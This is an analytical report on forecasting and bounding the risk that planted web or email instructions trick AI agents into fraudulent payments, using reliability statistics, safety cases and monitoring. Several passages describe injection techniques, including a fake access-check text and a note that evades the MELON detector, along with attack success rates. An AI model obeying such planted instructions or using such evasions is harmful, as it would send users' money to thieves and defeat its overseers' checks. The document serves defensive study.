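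A falling price for attack tools could mean that sellers are competing for customers or that the tools don't work. The way sellers charge is more informative. A seller who charges a subscription earns money even if every attack fails, while one who takes a share of the proceeds earns money only when customers steal something. Similarly, spammers working on commission were a sign that the pharmacies they advertised were making sales.

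Heavy reuse is normal for harmless text, so it is a useful signal only for text meant to steal. The early signs of that kind of reuse are modest. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that Zscaler linked the fake documentation page to a GitHub account and found ten repositories in total tied to malicious sites of this kind. Some of the sites demanded small payments to settle a copyright dispute or download a market analysis. One person trying several cover stories falls far short of 100 unrelated hosts, but a template might start to spread this way. A count of exact templates would miss attackers who have a language model reword every copy, so reviewers should group texts by what they ask for.

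Confirmed losses are the most convincing indicator and probably the slowest. Zscaler's researchers checked the scammer's cryptocurrency wallet and, according to SC Media, found some payments but none for 0.0012 ether, the amount demanded on the page. A Zscaler research director suspects that the scammer kept the sums between $1 and $5 to avoid triggering fraud alerts or exceeding an agent's spending limit. If so, many victims would never notice, which makes a count of zero confirmed losses weaker evidence that no one lost money.

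The share aimed at payments comes from Unit 42, which classed 6.2% of the attempts in its records as seeking unauthorized transactions. These attempts include instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal, to buy running shoes, and to donate to a site with 3D models, so not all of them come from professional thieves. The share can also rise because pranks become rarer, so the threshold requires the number of payment attempts to rise as well.

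Forecasters can decide in advance how much a crossed threshold should change their minds. Suppose they put the chance that large-scale theft is getting under way at 20%. They think an indicator would cross its threshold 60% of the time if that were true, and 10% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, a crossing raises the chance to:

**(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%**

A second crossing would raise it to 90% if the two indicators were independent, but they usually won't be. One well-publicized tool could lower prices, spread a template and push up the share aimed at payments, so the second crossing should count for less than the formula implies.

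### Published forecasts and how to score them

Several companies have published forecasts, but none of them seems to have put a probability or a number on planted instructions.

Google's forecast that attempts will grow gives no date beyond "the near future". In July 2026, Proofpoint wrote that organizations would probably see new techniques in the coming months, such as calendar invitations and malicious ads. The October invoice campaign fits Proofpoint's broader warning about hidden text in email but used neither of those techniques, so whether Proofpoint was right depends on which statement is scored.

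Infosecurity Magazine's *Forrester* covers two broader predictions by research firms. Forrester predicted a breach powered by agentic AI in 2026, which could come true without any planted instruction. Gartner predicted in March 2025 that within two years AI agents would halve the time criminals need to hijack exposed accounts. Gartner's prediction has a figure and a deadline, but it concerns agents that attackers use.

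Existing expert surveys don't provide a forecast. The security practitioners who ranked prompt injection first in OWASP's list were saying what worries them most, not estimating how many incidents there will be. It would be useful to survey experts on the probability of specific events by specific dates.

One such question might be: "By the end of 2027, will at least ten losses to planted instructions have been confirmed by wallet or bank records?" The Brier score is a common way to grade the answers:

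**score = (probability given − outcome)²**

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster has to average less than that over many questions, because a single hit or miss shows very little.

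Forecasts of prevalence need a range instead. For an 80% range, the usual interval score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, and lower scores are better. Since the plausible values differ by factors of ten, it makes sense to measure both width and distance on a logarithmic scale (base 10). Suppose one forecaster predicts 0.5 to 1.5 theft texts per million pages and another predicts 0.1 to 5. If the answer turns out to be 1, the narrow range scores 0.5 and the wide one 1.7. If the answer is 10, the narrow range scores 8.7 and the wide one 4.7, a larger gap because distance outside the range adds more to the score than extra width does.

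Scoring a forecast also requires establishing what happened, and incident databases may not be reliable enough for that. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) is an AI-written entry about the two campaigns that Zscaler documented, and it lists financial losses among the results. The wallet check, however, found no payment of the amount demanded. A forecast of a confirmed loss would therefore be scored as correct based on the database entry but not based on the wallet check.

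For prevalence, the scorers should fix the search phrases, the unit of counting and the web archive before the forecast period begins. If they later improve the detector, they should also run the new version on the old snapshot. Otherwise the improvement could look like a surge in attacks, as probably happened with SpamBrain and spam sites.

Forecasters should also compare every forecast with two simple rules, "no change" and "the same growth as last year". A complex model is worth using only if it is more accurate than both over several periods. Scoring each kind of planted instruction separately keeps an easy forecast about pranks from hiding a bad one about theft. Yearly deadlines reveal errors while people can still act on them.

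## Why a quiet record does not show future safety

Suppose an operator's agents completed 3 million tasks last year and, as far as anyone knows, no planted instruction succeeded. The operator may see little need for a forecast. A standard calculation turns that record into an upper limit on the risk, but the limit applies only to last year's conditions.

### Three divided by n

If every task has the same chance *p* of ending in a successful attack, and the tasks are independent, the chance of *n* tasks without a success is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

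**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n**

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. For 3 million tasks with no successful attack, the bound is one successful attack per million tasks.

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a statistics textbook, gives the conditions: the events must be independent, with only two possible outcomes and a constant probability. Attackers can break the last condition by planting more instructions, even if the agent doesn't change. If they plant three times as many next year and the agents resist them exactly as well as before, the bound for the year rises to 3 per million. If the growth is smooth, the bound reaches almost 5 per million by the end of the year. If the number of tasks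 also doubles to 6 million, the bound allows 18 successful attacks next year, compared with 3 last year.

The rule fails completely if attacks begin only after the operator has collected the record. An agent that has never read a planted instruction will have a perfect record, whether it would obey all such instructions or none. If attackers then plant instructions in one task in 2,000, as in the example fleet, the chance of a successful attack could be as high as one in 2,000 per task, 500 times the bound.

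Counting encounters is therefore more informative than counting tasks. The table assumes that the operator's agents read 50 pages per task, like those in the example fleet.

| Planted instructions in last year's pages | Encounters in 3 million tasks | 95% upper bound on the attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per million (all kinds) | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 per million (theft, fraud and sabotage) | 15 | 18% |
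| None | 0 | 100% |

A record of 3 million tasks may thus contain only 15 tests of the kind that matters most. (With so few, 3/n is slightly too high, so the 18% comes from the exact formula.)

The operator also has to notice successful attacks, and small thefts like the one attempted through the fake license page are easy to miss. If operators detect only one success in ten, a clean record of 3 million tasks supports a bound of 10 per million rather than 1 per million. OWASP's low incident count also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

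### When the mix of demands changes

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem. A reactor's protection system has to shut the reactor down in several kinds of emergency, and engineers test it with simulated ones. At Sizewell B, a British power station, they ran 5,000 of these tests to support a claim that the system would fail in no more than one in 1,000 emergencies. The usual way to estimate a failure rate from tests works only if each kind of emergency makes up the same share of the tests as it will of the emergencies in operation.

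Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out what happens when the shares differ. At 95% confidence, their bound is:

**bound ≈ 3 × the largest value of (share in operation ÷ number of tests), over all kinds of demand**

In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests, only 6 of them (0.2%) of a certain rare kind. If demands in operation have the same mix, the bound is 0.1%. If the rare kind grows to 10.2% of demands, the formula multiplies the bound by 51, to 5.1%, while an exact calculation gives 4.0%. The system has not changed, but almost all of the 3,000 tests are now irrelevant to the main risk.

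For agents, the rare kind of demand is a task that includes a planted instruction. The method assumes that the chance of failure on each kind of demand stays the same while the mix of demands changes. It can therefore account for more copies of planted texts that agents have already encountered, but not for new texts that are better written.

### How long a clean record lasts

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much testing would support the failure rates that regulators wanted for critical software. Civil aircraft, for example, were supposed to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. For an assessor with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system will run for another *t* hours, after *t₀* hours without failure, is:

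**chance of no failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)**

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Before giving a system an even chance of lasting a billion hours, engineers would need to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, about 114,000 years.

The same formula works with tasks in place of hours. Tripling the attack rate has the same effect as tripling the number of future tasks.

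| Next year, after 3 million clean tasks | Chance of no successful attack |
|---|---|
| 3 million tasks, same attack rate | 50% |
| 6 million tasks, same attack rate | 33% |
| 3 million tasks, three times the attacks | 25% |
| 6 million tasks, three times the attacks | 14% |

Strong prior knowledge can improve these odds, but Littlewood and Strigini found that nearly all the confidence has to come from it. An assessor who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after testing for a thousand must practically have believed in the million from the start. A developer's good history doesn't justify that much confidence either. If eight earlier products all met their target, Laplace's rule of succession gives only a 90% chance that the ninth will.

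The argument assumes a constant failure rate and testing that represents real use. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that software's reliability is defined only for a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" of one environment in a way that would predict reliability in another. They also noted that Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on January 15, 1990.

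### Carrying a record into a new environment

Later work looked for claims that a modest record could support. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) studied how companies cautiously introduce self-driving cars. A company runs a few cars and, if they operate safely, uses that record to justify running more. The researchers calculated how much farther the fleet can drive before the chance of an accident exceeds an agreed limit, and called this distance the "confidence horizon". Each safe mile extends the horizon, but a growing fleet reaches it sooner.

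This method is called conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor has to state a complete probability distribution for the failure rate before seeing the record, and few people can justify one. In the conservative version, the assessor only has to state a belief they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some level. They then report the least favorable result from all the distributions that fit this belief.

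A confident prior belief that a self-driving car is safe reduces the driving needed to demonstrate it. By the classical calculation, the car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as the average American driver. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than that driver needs 69 million miles. Both figures assume that the risk is the same for every mile and independent of what happened on other miles.

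To apply the method to agents in a simple case, suppose an assessor is 90% confident that no planted instruction will ever succeed against the agent, and has no opinion about the other 10%. After 3 million clean tasks, the chance of another 3 million clean ones is at least 97%, compared with 50% in the table above. Even if attacks triple, the chance is still at least 95%.

But these reassuring figures come mostly from the 90% belief, which would be very hard to defend because the automated attacker built by Chen and colleagues succeeded against every agent they tested. Under the conservative method, a clean record provides little assurance without a strong prior belief.

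*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) also extends the method to changes of environment, but only in one direction. Its example is a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The goal is to show that it fails in at most one in 1,000 in summer.

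After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter ones, the assessor can be 84.4% confident in the claim. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises that to 89.9%, about as much as adding 120 summer ones would. Further winter scenarios add less and less confidence because the assessor still has some doubt that the two seasons are comparable.

To reuse last year's record in this way, an operator would need good reason to believe that next year will be no worse. For planted instructions, the evidence suggests that it will be worse, at least for theft and fraud. The framework also assumes that the car stays the same, and it does not yet cover software updates. AI developers replace their models often, so both the agent and its environment will usually have changed.

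Analysts have projected how often human drivers will need to take over from self-driving cars. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) supports using such projections for planning but argues against basing safety decisions directly on them. Adding a growth trend to the record of planted instructions calls for at least as much caution, because the data are worse.

A small chance that conditions will change can outweigh the whole record. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which 90% of new airliner models have at most one accident per 10 million flights, but the other 10% have one per 100 flights. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the bad 10%. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) argues that risk estimates should include the chance that the safety argument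 is wrong, and cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where it was wrong.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk to the operator's agents stays at one per million tasks, and a 10% chance that a wave of attacks raises it to one per 1,000. The expected risk is then about 100 per million tasks. Safe flights gradually build evidence that an airliner model is safe, but additional months without attackers are much weaker evidence that none will arrive.

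### Drift and response

An attack rate can change through drift or response. Drift is change that would happen whatever a particular defender did, such as when attack tools get cheaper, more people give their agents access to money, or other crimes become less profitable. Response is change that happens because attackers react to what the defender does.

Scans of the web and reports from other companies can help an operator estimate drift. Response is harder to estimate because it begins only after the defense is in place, so no earlier record can include it.

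Attackers may respond to a defense by rewording their texts or sending more of them, as spammers did when filters improved. If an operator screens email but not calendar invitations, attackers also have a reason to switch to invitations, even if nobody has used them for attacks before. The old record would then show no attacks through the channel that has become the main danger.

The attack success rate can change too. Brown and Cox (2011) point out in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that it depends on the attacker's patience, because a patient attacker waits for good odds instead of trying anything. Someone could likewise buy access to a popular agent, test hundreds of texts in private, and plant only those that work. A few such attackers could sharply raise the low success rates measured in the field without planting many more texts.

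Attackers can also respond to published safety claims. Suppose a developer reports that its agent resists 99.9% of planted instructions in email but only 95% in shared documents. The report is honest and useful to customers, but attackers can also use it to decide where to concentrate. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks and chooses the middle one, because the defender will have prepared for the two most likely and the two least likely probably won't work. Any ranking the defender produces will then be wrong. If the attacker instead chooses whatever the defender ranks as most likely to succeed, any ranking will be right, even a random one.

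Brown and Cox note that publishing credible information about defenses can also deter attackers, an effect that does not exist for earthquakes or worn-out machine parts.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

US government analysts have used a formula much like the one for expected harm from planted instructions to decide which bridges, power stations and ports to protect from terrorists:

**risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence**

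The formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence" multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and the damage if it does. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objects that the formula ignores correlations between the three terms, that the resulting risks can't simply be added together, and that the terms are subjective and ambiguous. He also argues that it doesn't show how best to divide a defense budget.

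Correlation matters because attackers prefer targets that are both easy and valuable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company runs two agents. Attacks on the payment agent succeed 2% of the time, and each success costs the company $1,000. Attacks on the search agent succeed 0.1% of the time, and each success costs $10. The average success rate is 1.05% and the average cost is $505, so multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of about $2,650 from 500 attacks. But if attackers aim all 500 at the payment agent, the expected loss is $10,000.

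A defender who uses the formula can also overestimate the benefit of a defense. Suppose an attacker can earn $300 a day by planting instructions in a company's email or $250 a day by planting them in its shared documents, but has time for only one. The attacker chooses email. The company then installs a filter that cuts the income from email to $30 a day. Because nobody has attacked its documents, the company expects the attacker to lose $270 a day, but the attacker switches to documents and loses only $50.

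A defense can even make things worse. In another example from Brown and Cox, a defender has records of two types of attack and can protect against only one. Some of the attackers are experts and others are beginners, but the defender doesn't know this. Type A has succeeded 46% of the time and type B 11%, so protecting against A looks like the obvious choice.

| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
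|---|---|---|
| Experts | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Beginners | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| **All attackers** | **505 of 1,100 (46%)** | **110 of 1,011 (11%)** |

Type B is easier for both groups. Its overall success rate is low only because beginners made nearly all the attempts. If the defender blocks type A and everyone switches to B, with the success rates in the table, successes rise from 615 to about 1,030. Based on B's overall rate of 11%, the defender would have expected about 230.

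Cox recommends a two-level model instead. For each possible defense, the analyst works out the attacker's best reply, then picks the defense that leaves the defender best off after that reply. In the email example, the analyst would see that filtering email alone saves only $50, and might split the budget between email and documents.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the formula in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk and argued that probabilities always depend on what the analyst currently knows, for storms as well as terrorism. After Brown and Cox criticized this, Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already take terrorists' knowledge into account, and that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work on real problems.

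Brown and Cox's rejoinder, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), answered that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. It also questioned the accuracy of a US system for predicting political crises, which Ezell had cited. An evaluation had found that a naive model relying largely on past values could come close to the system's targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Such a model scores well because most countries stay at peace or at war from one period to the next, but it misses every new outbreak. Similarly, an operator who forecasts "no attacks this month" from a quiet record may be right month after month and then miss the first attack.

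Ezell and colleagues are right that a decision needs some estimate of expected harm. Without one, an operator can't tell a $200 problem from a $20,000 one. They are also partly right to object to toy counterexamples, which show that the formula can reverse a ranking but not how often it does. Brown and Cox have the better argument about choosing defenses, because the formula treats the threat as a fixed number and so can't predict how attackers will respond to a defense.

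Storms don't change in response to defenses, while terrorists do, and planted instructions fall somewhere in between. Most come from people who copy a template and have never studied any particular operator, so counting them is a reasonable way to estimate the risk over the next few months. But the thieves who sent fake invoices to financial controllers had chosen their victims, and would probably adapt to a company's defenses. An estimate of the present risk from such thieves is a poor guide to how well a new filter will work against them.

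### One weakness in every copy

The 3/n rule also assumes that tasks are independent, but copies of the same model tend to react to the same text in the same way. Suppose the 1,500 encounters in the operator's record involved only 50 different texts, and the agent always responds the same way to each one. The record then contains only 50 independent trials, and the bound on the success rate of a new text is about 6%, not 0.2%. This is a realistic concern because a few templates account for most planted text on the web.

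*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation and still get a conservative bound. This accounts for repetition in the tests, but the assessor still needs some idea of how strong the dependence could be.

Shared weaknesses also change the pattern of losses. The table compares two example fleets, each with 500 encounters a day and a 1% success rate. In the first, every encounter is independent. In the second, all 500 encounters each day involve the same new text, which works either on every agent or on none.

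| | Independent encounters | One shared text a day |
|---|---|---|
| Average successes per day | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of a day with no successes | 0.7% | 99% |
| Chance of 100 such days in a row | Practically zero | 37% |
| Typical loss on a day with successes | About $200 | $20,000 |

The average loss is $200 a day in both cases. With independent encounters, a quiet week would be strong evidence that the success rate had fallen. With shared texts, more than a third of fleets would go 100 days without a loss, even though they were no safer than expected. Real fleets fall between these two cases because agents have different tools and users, and a model may not respond the same way every time.

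Using several different models should help, but less than one might expect. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, separate teams wrote programs for the same job in the hope that their mistakes would differ. Combining the programs improved reliability much less than it would have if they had failed independently. Some of the mistakes were similar, and some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to make another fail. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, also found clear evidence that using different versions improves reliability somewhat.

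An operator may have a second model check the first one's actions. If each misses 1% of planted instructions independently, both will miss one in 10,000. But if the second model also misses half of the instructions that the first one misses, both will miss one in 200. A believable request for a license fee in the middle of a coding job could easily be hard for any model to recognize as planted.

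## Safety arguments that can live with a changing attack rate

A safety case for an agent has to cover attacks nobody has made yet, at a rate nobody can measure in advance. Developers can assume the attack happens, give the safety claim an expiry date, promise to withdraw the claim when monitoring shows trouble, or limit what the agent can do. The example fleet, with 500 encounters and $200 of expected harm a day against a threshold of $1,000, shows how well each approach works.

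### Assuming the attack happens

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives operators of nuclear power plants in the United States a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a plant's guards must be able to stop, so operators don't have to estimate how often terrorists will attack. The description includes well-trained, heavily armed outsiders who may have help from an employee. The Commission also stages mock attacks to test whether the guards can stop such attackers. The requirement has an upper limit, since a plant doesn't have to be able to fight off a foreign army.

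The equivalent claim for an agent is that an attacker of a stated ability who has put a text in front of the agent will cause no more than a stated average loss. This claim depends on the attack success rate and the harm per success, but not on prevalence or the encounter rate. The developer has to describe the attacker precisely enough to test against, for example as someone who knows how the defenses work, can try 200 versions of a text on a private copy of the agent, and can email any user. The developer then needs a test with attackers at least that capable, and a limit on the harm one success can cause.

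Most published success rates come from system cards, the safety reports that AI companies release with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.79% resistance to planted instructions, up from 96.23%, a drop in the failure rate from 3.77% to 0.21%. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a failure rate of 2.87% for a sibling model, almost 14 times as high. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. VentureBeat and the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) give numbers from Anthropic's system cards for other models.

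In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, but gives no rates. The table's figure for a Google model comes from the automated attacks by Chen and colleagues. The last row is from *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of models from several companies.

| Source | Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
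|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Digital Applied | Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 0.41% |
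| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Automated attacker, average per attack | 0.21% |
| Cross | GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection test | 2.87% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's collected attacks, 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | Browser tasks, up to 64 attempts | 30.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Browser tasks, up to 64 attempts | 92.9% |
| *INFUSE* | Average of many models | Attacks on undefended agents | 19.6% |

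The tests differ too much for these figures to form a ranking. Opus 4.6 went from 0% in a restricted coding setting to 78.6% in a graphical interface. A safety case therefore needs a rate for the setting where people will use the agent.

The safety argument also needs to state a number of attempts. If each attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 12 attempts would succeed more than 90% of the time. But with 200 attempts, the measured rate was only 78.6%. This suggests that about a fifth of scenarios resist all 200 attempts, while some are breached within a few, and a patient attacker would look for those.

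Newer models are generally harder to trick, but not always. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI saw a drop in the two models' resistance to jailbreaks, which are users' own attempts to get around a model's rules. Resistance to planted instructions may not have dropped too, but a developer can't assume that a result for one version holds for the next.

### Why fixed tests flatter a defense

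*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and planted instructions. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

The researchers' automated attacks work in a loop. A program proposes candidate texts, runs them against the defended model, scores how close each one came to succeeding, and uses the best to write the next batch. In one version the program trains a language model to write better attacks, and in another a language model modifies successful texts to produce new ones. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario.

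One of the defenses, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model doesn't lose track of the request. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against it about 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful text was written to look like an access check that the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task, so reminding the agent of the task didn't help.

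MELON, a more elaborate defense, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarize. If the agent tries to use the same tools again, MELON flags the outside text as containing an instruction. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked. An attacker who did know reached 95% by adding a note that told any system that was only summarizing to ignore the instructions.

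A fixed test set consists of attacks that worked on some earlier model. Developers often train their defenses on those attacks or similar ones, so a good score partly reflects familiarity with the test. One defense trained this way let through 2% of a standard test's fixed attacks but 96% of the adapted ones.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defense, and they did not study how few resources that would take. The 90% figures are therefore not forecasts of what thieves will achieve. Nasr and colleagues also credit detectors with stopping some unsophisticated attacks, and such attacks are most of what web scans have found so far. But adaptive results are the relevant evidence for the claim "an attacker of this ability will fail".

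Adaptive tests go out of date too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that Siren, the only public adaptive attacker that others can rerun, now has a very low success rate even against the previous generation of models. A new attacker, a swarm of AI agents that share notes as they search, still found planted instructions that worked. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the test attacker is old.

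A large number of attacks does not guarantee variety. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) describes a comparison of two attack tools used against one small model. One tool produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, then tried new attacks on 40 tasks chosen because they were easy to break. The strongest of these attacks succeeded on 19 tasks against the version trained on the larger collection and on 11 against the other version.

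That gap could be due to chance in a test of 40, but three of the four setups showed the same pattern. The researchers suspect that the tools kept rewording a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. A developer who reports thousands of failed attacks should therefore also report how many different techniques those attacks used.

OpenAI's figures for Astra don't show how a new attacker working specifically against it would do. The 0.21% comes from automated attacks built on GPT-Red, the system OpenAI introduced in *GPT-Red* (2026), and OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra. Gray Swan's attackers wrote their texts in early 2026, before Astra's release.

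Even with a trustworthy success rate, a developer has to account for the number of attacks. Suppose that every one of the fleet's million daily tasks contained a planted instruction and 0.21% of them worked. Then 2,100 attacks would succeed each day and, at $40 each, cost $84,000. To stay under the $1,000 threshold, the average success would have to cost less than 48 cents. A developer who assumes that fewer tasks are attacked needs a forecast to choose the number. Assuming that every task is attacked works best for rare, severe harms, where the developer wants every attempt to fail.

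### A claim with an expiry date

A developer who does rely on a forecast can state how long it will hold. Let *m* be the safety margin, meaning the threshold divided by today's expected harm, and let *g* be the factor by which expected harm grows each year. Harm reaches the threshold after *T* years, when *g* to the power *T* equals *m*. Taking logarithms gives:

**T = ln m ÷ ln g**

The claim then becomes "expected harm will stay below $1,000 a day until this date". Supporting it requires a measurement of present harm and a defensible upper estimate of growth.

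The claim lasts 2.1 years with a tenfold margin if the attack rate grows 3.04-fold a year (Google's 32% quarterly rise, compounded). If the number of tasks also doubles every year, it lasts 1.3 years. The table shows how long the claim lasts for three margins at four growth rates. The fastest rate is based on the upper end of the uncertainty around the 32% figure, assuming counts of about a hundred, and is doubled to account for the growth in tasks.

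| Growth in expected harm per year | Fivefold margin | Tenfold margin | Hundredfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.52 times | 3.8 years | 5.5 years | 11 years |
| 3.04 times | 1.4 years | 2.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 6.08 times | 0.9 years | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 17.2 times | 0.6 years | 0.8 years | 1.6 years |

Suppose the attack rate grows exponentially at a steady pace. Making an agent ten times safer, so that a tenfold margin becomes a hundredfold one, then only doubles how long the safety claim holds. To keep the claim true as growth continues, the developer has to keep finding tenfold improvements at regular intervals.

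The uncertainty about growth matters at least as much as the size of the margin. If the number of tasks stays constant, a tenfold margin could last anywhere from 1.1 to 32 years across the interval for the 32% figure. A date in the middle of that range would have no real basis. It is more cautious to set a date near the early end, then count again and set a new one.

The developer also needs time to act before the claim expires. The example fleet has a fivefold margin, which growth of 6.08 times a year would use up in a little under 11 months. If a redesign takes three months, work on it has to start within eight.

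The formula assumes smooth growth, but a sudden tenfold jump in the attack rate would use up a tenfold margin in a day. If the chance of such a jump is 20% a year, the chance of at least one within 1.3 years is about 25%. About one in four claims of this kind would then fail before their date, even if the developer had estimated the underlying growth perfectly.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

Other industries deal with surprises by checking the safety case against what happens in operation. *UL 4600*, a safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, requires "safety performance indicators", which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case may have stopped being true. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes their purpose as updating a case based on the "world as imagined" with information from the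 "world as observed". It also covers dynamic safety cases, in which engineers continuously gather evidence and revise the argument when that evidence requires it.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends comparing the rates in a safety case, such as how often a technique works, with the actual rates after release. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds alert thresholds, indicators linked to particular claims, and timestamps that connect each piece of evidence to a version of the system.

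For planted instructions, the claim is that the operator will notice a rise in attacks and reduce the risk before expected harm passes the threshold. The operator needs an indicator that rises with harm, an estimate of the delay, and a response that people have practiced.

The delay depends on the kind of change. Suppose the fleet's operator learns of one successful attack in ten. At the present rate of five successes a day, that gives 15 reports in 30 days. The operator sets the trigger at 30 reports in 30 days, which chance alone would produce in fewer than one in 2,000 such periods.

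If successes grow smoothly by a factor of 6.08 a year, the count reaches 30 after about 155 days and expected harm reaches the threshold after about 325 days. That leaves the operator about 170 days to respond, which should be plenty.

For a sudden campaign, a simple approximation is:

**delay = reporting lag + extra reports needed ÷ (share reported × successes per day)**

Suppose one well-written text raises successes from 5 a day to 100 overnight. If victims complain immediately, the 15 extra reports arrive in about 1.5 days. If victims take two weeks to notice a missing payment, the reports take 15.5 days to arrive, and the fleet loses about $62,000 in that time, four times what the threshold allows for that period.

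Almost all of that delay is the time victims take to notice, so a more sensitive trigger would barely help. Checking payments directly would help much more. For example, the operator could investigate any wallet that receives money from several users' agents on the same day.

Once the trigger goes off, the operator needs to respond quickly. Gavish describes a central policy engine at Google that controls when the system asks users for confirmation, how it cleans links, and which tools it may use in sequence. Google can change these settings through configuration, which is faster than updating a model. This kind of control lets an operator narrow the claim without withdrawing the whole product, for instance by switching off payments to new recipients.

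Monitoring fails if the indicator doesn't rise when attacks do. Victims may never report thefts of a few dollars, and a detector will show a reassuring fall in attempts once attackers have learned to evade it. Monitoring also fails if the operator isn't willing to act on the result. When crossing a threshold would mean switching off a profitable feature, the operator has a reason to explain the reports away, so it should set the threshold and the response in advance and have someone outside the product team enforce them.

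### Limiting what the agent can do

In its 2026 guidance, Coker reports, OWASP advises designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. "Excessive agency", meaning more tools, permissions or autonomy than an application needs, rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's latest top ten. To reduce this risk, OWASP recommends giving the agent fewer tools, with fewer functions and permissions.

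One kind of safety argument claims that an agent can't cause more than a stated loss, even if it obeys a planted instruction. To defend the claim, the developer has to list every permitted action with its worst outcome and show that ordinary software outside the model enforces the limits.

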